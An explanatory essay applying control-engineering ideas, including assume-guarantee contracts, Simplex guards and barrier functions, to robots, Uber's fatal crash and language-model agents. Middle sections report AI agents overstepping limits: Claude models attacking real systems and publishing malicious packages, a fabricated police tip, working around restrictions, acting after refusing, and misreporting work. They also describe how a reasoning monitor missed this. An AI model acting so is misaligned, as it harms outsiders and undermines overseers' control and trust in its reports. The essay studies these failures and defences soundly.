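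With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer clear, and avoiding her required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent and needless manoeuvre. The operator was supposed to step in, but received no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of impact. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

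The one-second delay probably mattered less than the wrong predictions before it. The software's limits allowed braking to build up only gradually, reaching full permitted strength after 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking without the delay would have slowed the car by only about 10 miles per hour before impact.

The automated system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

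The operator was also a controller, with the automated car as the controlled process. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact. Uber supervised its operators in another control loop above hers. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber said its managers checked the recordings infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017.

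The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency among the contributing factors.

Not every part of this system was sound. The operator was not doing her job, and a path predictor that leaves out people crossing mid-block is a poor one even if it runs exactly as designed. But the sensors, the predictor, the emergency rule and the brakes would each have passed an inspection against their own specifications. The trouble was that each part depended on assumptions about the others. The emergency rule was reasonable only if an attentive person was ready to brake, and relying on that person was reasonable only if emergencies came with some warning.

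Uber changed several of these things before it resumed testing. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. Volvo's system stayed on, and two people rode in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The result is encouraging, but engineers can adjust software for a crash they already know about, which they can't do for the next one.

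### Contracts between components

Engineers can look for such mismatches in advance by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each component. A contract states what the component guarantees if its inputs and surroundings meet certain assumptions. The parts fit together if each component's assumptions follow from what other components guarantee or from facts about the surroundings.

The contract for the delivery robot's person detector assumes daylight and a clean lens. It guarantees that the reported distance to the nearest person is at most 0.5 metres wrong and at most 0.2 seconds old. The brake controller's contract assumes distance readings at least that accurate and recent, a person who stands still, a robot speed of at most 2 metres per second, and a stopping distance of at most 1.5 metres. It guarantees that the robot stops before it touches the person.

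The controller brakes as soon as the reported distance falls to 2.5 metres. In the worst case, the person was really 2 metres away when the camera took the image. The robot has since travelled 0.4 metres and needs another 1.5 to stop, which leaves 10 centimetres. In symbols, write A₁ and G₁ for the detector's assumption and guarantee, and A₂ and G₂ for the controller's. Given the other facts about speed and surroundings:

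if A₁ holds, and G₁ implies A₂, then G₂ holds

Suppose the makers install a better detector, which is never more than 0.2 metres wrong but takes 0.5 seconds per image. In the worst case, the person was 2.3 metres away when the image was taken. The robot has since travelled 1 metre and needs another 1.5 metres to stop, so it hits the person. The new detector is more accurate than the old one and the controller hasn't changed, so separate tests of accuracy and braking would both look fine. Comparing the contracts would reveal the problem, because the detector takes 0.5 seconds and the controller assumes 0.2. As with the small-gain theorem, this check doesn't require knowing how the component works inside.

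Feedback complicates the argument because it can make two components' guarantees depend on each other. The detector might work only while the robot moves slowly enough to avoid blurred images, and the controller might keep the robot slow only while the detector works. The reasoning is sound if it moves forward in time, so that good readings up to now ensure a safe speed for the next step, and that speed ensures the next good reading. Without this order, both contracts could be true while the detector and the speed limit fail together.

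Developers can rarely write down a contract for a learned component. An assumption such as "daylight and a clean lens" is easy to check, but a network may still fail when it holds, perhaps on a person behind a large umbrella or for a reason nobody has thought of. The contract would need to assume something like "images similar enough to the training images", and developers have no agreed test for that. For the guarantee, they usually have only a measured error rate. Perception contracts don't solve this problem, because somebody still has to check that the network meets them, and check again each time it is retrained.

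### Probabilistic contracts around a language-model agent

A component that can't guarantee a property in every case may still guarantee it with a known probability. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts based on such guarantees for agents that use a language model to plan and act. They argue that such an agent needs at least three layers of checks, and that any single-layer design must leave a gap.

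In one example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. Three layers control the robot, and each assumes what the previous one guarantees. The user layer compares the language model's plan with the request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present situation, and blocks the visit to room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for example by stopping it when a resident steps into the corridor.

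The argument for three layers rests on timing. The facts needed to judge a plan, a situation and a movement become available one after another, so no check made at a single moment can cover all three. This is convincing, but one program could run from start to finish and receive the facts as they arrive. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would contain the three stages. If so, their argument shows that an agent needs checks at three times, but gives weaker support for requiring engineers to build and certify three separate layers.

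The argument also requires the stages to be more separable than they are. Whether a visit disturbs a resident can depend on whether the resident is asleep, which nobody knows until the robot or a carer looks. The proposal allows lower layers to report problems upwards so that the user layer can revise the plan, but by then the operational layer has already relied on a judgement about the plan that was not final.

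The probabilities raise further questions. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold on a given task. Without any assumption about independence, all three hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers is 99% reliable, the whole task is safe at least 97% of the time. Over 100 independent tasks at 97%, the chance that all are safe is only about 5%, so a busy care home would need each layer to be far more than 99% reliable.

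Bensalem and colleagues prefer an exact formula, which multiplies p₁ by the probability that the second guarantee holds when the first does, and by the probability that the third holds when the other two do. The formula is true of any three events, so it is not in itself a reason to use three layers. They claim that the layers let engineers measure each factor separately. To do so, engineers would need to know, for many runs, whether the plan matched what the caregiver wanted, which is a matter of judgement.

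Shared errors matter here too, because several layers may use the same language model. Suppose a fault in that model makes all three guarantees fail on the same 5% of tasks. The true probability of safety is then 95%, but the simple bound is only 85%. Bensalem and colleagues expect shared failures to make their bounds too cautious in this way. However, another of their formulas adds to the simple bound the probability that each pair of layers fails together. In this example it gives 100%, which is too high because the formula counts a failure of all three layers once too often. Adding only two thirds of the total for the pairs would give a valid bound, which here is exactly 95%.

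The evidence they cite is suggestive at best, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove their argument. On the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and the score was much lower for safe behaviour (30.4%) than for safe content (68.4%). They have sketched the architecture but not built it, and they list the missing pieces: statistical methods for runs in which each step depends on earlier ones, contracts that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly false, and an extension to several agents. A set of layers could also meet every contract by blocking every action.

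### Failures in teams of agents

When several language-model agents work on one task, each agent's output becomes another's input, and usually nobody has written a contract for the messages. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied how such teams fail. Human experts first read 150 traces, which are complete records of a team's work, and sorted the failures into types. They agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled a much larger set. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the final counts as 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks and 14 types of failure.

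The failure types fall into three groups. Problems of system design include agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history. Misalignment between agents covers breakdowns in communication, such as a conversation that restarts for no reason. Failures of verification include teams finishing without properly checking the result. Only the last group directly concerns checking, so a stricter final test would not address many of the failure types.

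The list of failure types is more reliable than any count of how often each occurs. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such teams, compared several language models as judges and found that they could disagree about why the same run had failed. The mix of failures also varied with the underlying model, so frequencies measured in 2025 teams may not hold for those of late 2026.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases from experiments in which agents jointly estimated probabilities. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. As in the braking example, they relied on an assumption that no component guaranteed. In another, the agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. Three agents that are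 each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would reach the right answer by majority vote about 90% of the time. That benefit can vanish if discussion makes them all give the same answer.

Teams whose agents work for different people or companies have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its list of failures in such teams with the earlier list by Cemri and colleagues. Some failures on the earlier list, such as the lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures appear only because the agents have private information and serve different interests. For example, an agent may do exactly what its own principal wants and thereby fail another agent's principal.

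*MAESTRO* reports that faulty runs often finish without any error message. A supervisor therefore can't rely on alarms to catch them and has to inspect the messages between agents and the final result.

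## How the difficulties appear in general-purpose AI systems

Unlike the delivery robot, which has one job, a general-purpose system does many kinds of tasks. Developers usually build it around a large language model with tools, such as programs that search the web, edit files or run commands. To keep such a system within limits, a control engineer would want a short description of its state, a safe set, a bound on model error, a known range of actions and a plant that stays the same. Nobody can fully supply any of these for a language model with tools.

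### A state too long to use

In a narrow sense, developers know a language model's state exactly. Apart from random sampling, its next output depends on its weights and its context (the text it is working from), and developers can store both. But the context can be as long as several books, and the state of the whole system also includes every file, website and account the model can reach. Engineers can describe the robot well enough to steer it with a few numbers, such as position and speed, but they have no comparable list for an agent halfway through a programming task. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to treat language models as dynamical systems and finds the field "fragmented, with no unified framework".

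A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, affected a part of the agent's state that nobody was monitoring. The software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Fixes Bug Causing Claude to Seem Forgetful, Repetitive* explains that it instead cleared the reasoning at every turn, so the agent kept losing the context of its earlier actions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

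An agent's account of what it has done may be wrong. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a user describes telling Claude to reread a file. The model reported that it had done so after loading only about a fifth of the text, and later it loaded even less. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that operators should rely on the record of the agent's commands, which showed how much it had loaded, rather than on the agent's summary.

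### Limits that nobody wrote down

The robot's safe set can be described in one sentence. A general-purpose agent may book a restaurant table and later edit a database, and no single safe set suits both tasks.

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

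A rule against all forms would have prevented this, but it would also stop an agent from booking the table. Whether a form is harmless depends on what the agent writes in it and who will act on it, which is much harder to check than an address on a map. Allowing only approved actions works for a narrow job, but an agent on random webpages could then do little. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says the company thinks clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some failures. It adds that the company also relies on other layers of defence because people give agents vague tasks every day.

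### Errors without a bound or a warning

Robust control needs a limit on model error, and Du and Chan had to assume one for language models. Designers could partly do without that limit if the component reliably signalled when its output was uncertain, because the rest of the system could then slow down or ask a person.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of such questions on which a model guesses instead of declining. In the firm's figures for October and November 2026, the rate ranged from 4% to 59% across models.

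These percentages leave out the questions that a model gets right. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another knows 50% and guesses on 11% of the rest. Their overall error rates are almost equal, at 5.9% and 5.5%, but the second model declines 89% of the questions it can't answer and the first only 41%. A designer who wants to hand difficult cases to a person would find the second model's refusals to answer far more useful, though the person would have many more cases to handle.

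Even a 4% rate is an average, so it doesn't limit how much harm a single wrong answer can do. The test also covers only factual questions. An agent that declines to name an obscure author may still give no sign that it has misunderstood which computer it is working on.

### An open-ended range of actions

Engineers could cap the robot's speed at 2 metres per second, regardless of its language model's output. Limiting the actions of an agent that can run commands is harder, because one command can install a program that makes new actions possible.

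People also see few of an agent's individual actions. Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code found that each user message triggered about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A user who corrects the agent only between messages is therefore often correcting something it did many actions ago, like a steering controller working from old measurements.

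Blocking an action may also lead the agent to try another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, sending sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a web-fetching tool. The company found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company defining this as a case where Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". When the robot's speed reaches its cap, the motors turn no faster, but an agent may respond to a limit on one tool by using another, so limiting each tool doesn't limit the system as a whole.

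### A component that its developer replaces

Stability margins and contracts apply to a particular component, but the maker of a general-purpose system often rents its language model from another company. That company may change the model or the software around it at any time.

Tests don't always reveal what such a change has done. The change behind the Claude Code bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trials by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it in some settings. When Anthropic later gave two models the faulty code and the surrounding code they needed, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The newer model did better here, but a team that relies on a model to review code can't assume that a replacement model will catch the same faults.

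Normal variation can hide a decline in quality for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first complaints looked much like the usual variation in user feedback, and the company didn't start investigating until late August. If an agent normally fails 5% of its tasks and a bug raises this to 7%, an operator would need to check about 1,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. Nearly all of those tasks may be unaffected if the bug occurs only in idle sessions.

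### Behaviour over a series of actions

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) examined whether an agent's actions match its stated intentions. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tools to read files, write files and run code, and set them four tasks with a limit of 10 turns each. Two tasks were dilemmas, such as whether to inflate a company's profit to save jobs. A third asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a harmless request for an average.

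Six of the seven models refused in writing to delete the record, but four of them then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the database repeatedly, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. Yu and colleagues call this safety drift. Their scoring counts any tool call on this task as a failure, even one that only reads a file, so the result doesn't mean all four models tried to delete the record.

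One paper uses the term operational hallucination for when an agent keeps acting as if a task were unfinished. The test for it was three or more identical tool calls in a row, which occurred in 5 of 14 runs on the dilemmas, 3 of 7 on the deletion task and 1 of 7 on the harmless task. In one run, an agent calculated the correct average early on, then kept recalculating it until it reached the turn limit.

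Yu and colleagues blame the design of the loop. When a model writes a refusal, the surrounding program treats it as more text and prompts the model for its next action, so the refusal doesn't stop the loop. This explanation fits their recordings, but the model matters too. Two of the seven models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3, didn't use their tools after refusing to delete the record and didn't get stuck in repetition on any task.

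The study is a small pilot. Each model had one run per task in the main comparison, the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and ten turns is a short run. The results show that a model can say one thing and do another, but not how often this happens in current agents or whether it gets worse over hours of work.

### The 2026 incidents as failures of control

Much longer recordings became available by accident. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models entered the real computer systems of outside organisations. The incidents consisted of seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions.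 According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but in fact they did.

The table separates three possible faults in the three incidents that Anthropic studied most closely, and in the case of the police tip.

| Model | Description of the environment | Response to evidence | Feedback to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrong about internet access; no list of permitted targets | Dismissed or ignored nearly all signs that the systems were real | Came from a later search of records |
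| Internal research model | The same | Tested whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, and later stopped | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was a permitted target | The same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (police tip) | Real website, as intended; no rule about forms | Invented a sighting | Police learned of the tip after 81 days |

The description of the test environment was wrong before the models acted. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The prompts therefore relied on isolation that no part of the system guaranteed. STPA and contracts are meant to expose this kind of mismatch. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated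 as planned. In July, when it knew of only three incidents, it had gone further and described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

By September the company had concluded that this was too generous to the models, above all to Mythos 5. That model published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database. It had briefly written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. Open's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that the model then took the computers' date, which was correctly set to 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were simulated.

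Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise evidence of a real system by showing each result from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. These copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly classified about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the remaining 27%.

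A second experiment tested whether a better reading of the evidence would have changed the model's actions. The researchers returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan, made the record look more clearly real, and let the model continue many times. The share of continuations that acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In control terms, the state estimate improved but the commands hardly depended on it, so better evidence of this kind would not have been enough to prevent those actions.

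The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The figure later jumped to about 40% after software automatically condensed the context to save space. This could happen without any change outside the model, so the wording of a summary appears to be part of the state. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

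Anthropic describes weaknesses in these figures. Other language models graded most of the answers, and edited records may not reproduce how the model would behave in the original setting. The large differences between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The other two models failed differently. The test software shut down the internal research model's assigned target after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model decided that the real internet was a sealed copy and broke into unrelated systems. It stopped once it recognised a real company, but this was partly luck, because in replays from the same moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop after about 180 actions on average. If the decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't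 know which is the case. Opus 4.7 understood its surroundings correctly but had no list of permitted targets, and it assumed it was allowed to attack a real company with the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

A wrong description can't explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a similar exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

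Feedback was poor throughout. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records after the fact. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. A monitor might not have helped. Anthropic tried one that reads a model's reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A monitor that relies on information from the component it watches can inherit that component's errors. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour.

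The police tip is the clearest failure of feedback. The model sent it on 18 July, and Fortune reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so a filter unrelated to Anthropic's test prevented any harm. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A correction made that late can change only future tests. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

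### Corrections in plain words and cheap tests

Language models also have an advantage over most of the components that control engineers deal with, such as vacuum tubes and camera networks, because an operator can tell a model in a sentence what it is getting wrong.

Anthropic replayed the recorded incidents in which Mythos 5 took harmful actions. Near the points where it took them, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. A controller could respond by repeating the reminder before every action. Because the model's behaviour depends on how recently it was told the rule, a description of its state should include when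 it was told as well as whether it was told.

Other plain statements also had strong effects. When Mythos 5 was told outright, in one line, that a system was live on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The researchers also told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, an instruction that takes almost no effort to add, and it then ended the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

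All these corrections require someone to know what to tell the model. A reminder about scope helps only if an operator has decided what the scope is, and Anthropic couldn't have told its models that the internet was real while it believed the models weren't connected to it.

The second advantage is that developers can rerun a language model from any recorded moment, change one line and repeat the trial hundreds of times. They are testing the real component, whereas car crash investigators have to rely on a simulation of the car. Developers can also search old records in bulk. In its wider search for similar incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four.

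Tests that take little effort to run are especially useful when a model is replaced. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the successors did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, and results from models that suspect a test may not carry over to real systems. Running many tests also doesn't help with situations that nobody has thought to include. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

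## Guards and fallbacks around an untrusted component

Developers can't test a component in every situation it will encounter, but they can check each action it proposes before the action takes effect. They add a guard, which allows or blocks the action, and a fallback, a simple behaviour that takes over when an action is blocked. Control engineers have combined guards and fallbacks in this way since the 1990s, at first to try new software on a running system without endangering it.

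### The Simplex architecture

The best-known guard-and-fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but can't prove the same of a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and they give it a time limit. A short test then checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead,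 so the final list is correctly sorted whatever the fast program does.

Control is harder, because often nobody can check that a command is correct. No short program can determine whether 1.4 metres per second is the right speed for the delivery robot at this moment. Sha's solution was to check only whether the system could still recover after the command. At each decision, a Simplex system does the following:

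1. The untrusted controller, such as the robot's learned planner, proposes a command.
2. The guard predicts every state that the system could be in at the next decision if it carries out the command.
3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from all of those states, the guard lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes control.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The guard allows only commands that leave the system in this region, so if the system starts there, the fallback can always keep it safe when the guard refuses a command. Like the small-gain theorem, this argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted component works.

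Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. The untrusted component can also be a person. In another of Sha's examples, a patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to be safe however often the button is pressed.

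The guard and the fallback must keep working when the untrusted component fails. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that puts the learned components and the safety-critical functions on one chip but isolates them from each other, so that a crash in a neural network can't stop the fallback. The fallback must also act in time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing methods for designing fallbacks set no deadline for correcting the system's course. If the delivery robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and its fallback starts 0.3 seconds late, the robot travels another 0.6 metres before it brakes.

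### A stopping rule for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, carries a heavy load and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its fallback is to brake to a stop. The guard decides every 0.1 seconds whether to let the planner keep control, using a distance reading that may be up to 0.5 metres too long. For a person who stands still, it should leave the planner in control only if the reading is more than

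v²/(2a) + v·Δt + e = 2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.7 metres

Here v is the speed, a the braking, Δt the time between decisions and e the largest sensor error. The first term is the stopping distance. The second is needed because the guard can't intervene until its next decision. If the reading is just above 2.7 metres, the person may be just over 2.2 metres away. By the next decision the robot has moved 0.2 metres closer, and it can still stop in the remaining 2 metres. In the worst case it stops almost touching the person, so a designer who wants a gap has to add one.

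At 1 metre per second, the same formula gives 1.1 metres. But the planner might speed the robot up during the next 0.1 seconds. If the robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, it may be moving at 1.1 metres per second when the guard next runs, so the guard should act at about 1.2 metres. Because the guard is designed without any assumption about the planner, it has to allow for the worst command the planner could give.

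The designer also needs a rule for returning control. If the planner regains control whenever the reading rises above the limit, a noisy sensor could make the robot alternate between braking and accelerating. In some systems, such switching causes instability even though each controller is stable by itself.

### Reachability analysis

The robot's rule fits on one line because the robot only has to stop before it reaches something ahead. For more complicated systems, engineers can compute the recoverable region by reachability analysis. They define a margin ℓ(x), which is positive when state x is safe and negative when it is unsafe, such as the distance between the robot and the person. For each state they then find the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does everything possible to stay safe:

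V(x) = max over policies of (min over future times t of ℓ(xₜ))

The recoverable region is the set of states where V(x) is at least zero, provided the fallback uses the best policy. If the robot can't steer, its best policy is to brake fully, so V is the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. When the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the person is 3 metres away, V is 1 metre. If the robot is moving at the same speed but the person is 1.5 metres away, V is −0.5 metres, and no command can prevent a collision.

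Few systems have such a simple formula, so a program usually divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the unsafe ones. With 100 values for each state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 cells, and one with six needs a trillion. The program can also assume the worst disturbance at every step, though the result holds only if real disturbances stay within the assumed range.

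### Control barrier functions

Engineers can avoid the grid with a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly in the safe set. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual condition. In every state, at least one available command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −c·h(x)

where c is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A filter replaces the planner's command with the closest one that meets this condition.

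For the robot, h can be the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. Suppose c = 1 per second and the robot is moving at 2 metres per second. When the person is 4 metres away, the robot may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 3 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 2 metres at full strength. These figures ignore sensor error and the time between decisions. The robot slows gradually, whereas a Simplex guard would not intervene at first and would then brake fully.

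The filter needs little computation while the robot runs, but engineers first have to find a suitable h. Using only the distance to the person as h doesn't work if the motors control acceleration, because changing the acceleration doesn't immediately change how fast the distance shrinks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the basic method requires the command to affect dh/dt directly, and refers to extensions for other cases.

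The condition may also require more than the hardware can do. Suppose a designer limits the robot's speed to c·(d − 0.5), where d is the distance to the person in metres. With c = 1, the limit is 2 metres per second when the robot is 2.5 metres from the person. As the robot approaches at that speed, the limit falls by 2 metres per second every second, twice as fast as the robot can brake. With c = 0.5, the brakes are strong enough, but the robot has to start slowing 4.5 metres away. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that detect such conflicts in advance for linear systems.

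Disturbances weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. For example, if the robot with c = 1 could change speed instantly, a person walking towards it at 0.3 metres per second could come within 0.2 metres, instead of the intended 0.5, before it backed away as fast as they approached.

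A filter can also leave the robot safe but stuck. If a lamp post stands directly ahead, the closest allowed command to "go straight on" may be "stop", and the robot stays stopped indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, as well as filters that send a system into endless cycles or ever further from its goal.

### Shields from temporal logic

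Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events, such as a rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". They treat safety as a game in which the environment can make any move that an abstract model of it allows, and the system responds. A program finds the states from which the system can always avoid breaking a rule, and a shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

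Suppose the delivery robot must never be on a crossing while the signal is red, and it takes 8 seconds to cross. Entering with 7 seconds of green left breaks no rule at that moment, but the robot will still be on the crossing when the signal turns red. The shield therefore blocks entry with 7 seconds left and allows it with 9.

A shield can list the safe actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It also works during training, when an agent would otherwise learn about dangers by running into them. The computation grows with the complexity of the rules and of the abstract model, but engineers can leave out of the model anything that doesn't affect the rules, such as the robot's cargo.

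As in any safety proof, the model has to cover everything that can happen in the real system. If crossing always takes 8 seconds in the model but a crowd slows the real robot to 12, the shield will let the robot enter too late.

### Stored backup plans

Reachability analysis, barrier functions and shields require engineers to work out in advance which states the system can recover from. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) moves most of this work to run time and does not require the fallback to be correct.

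The planner proposes one command. A second controller, also untrusted, extends it into a complete plan that ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. For the delivery robot, the plan might be "continue for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop". The guard checks the plan against a model. If the plan is safe throughout, the guard stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the guard continues with the plan it stored earlier.

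Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided the system starts with a safe plan and the guard accepts only safe plans. The stored plan is always safe from the current state, so the system can follow it at any time.

The tests used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well below the 500-foot standard. With the guard, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the guarded aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

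The guard also interfered less when the networks were too cautious. The networks kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the guarded system let them pass at 1,600 feet and fly closer to their direct routes.

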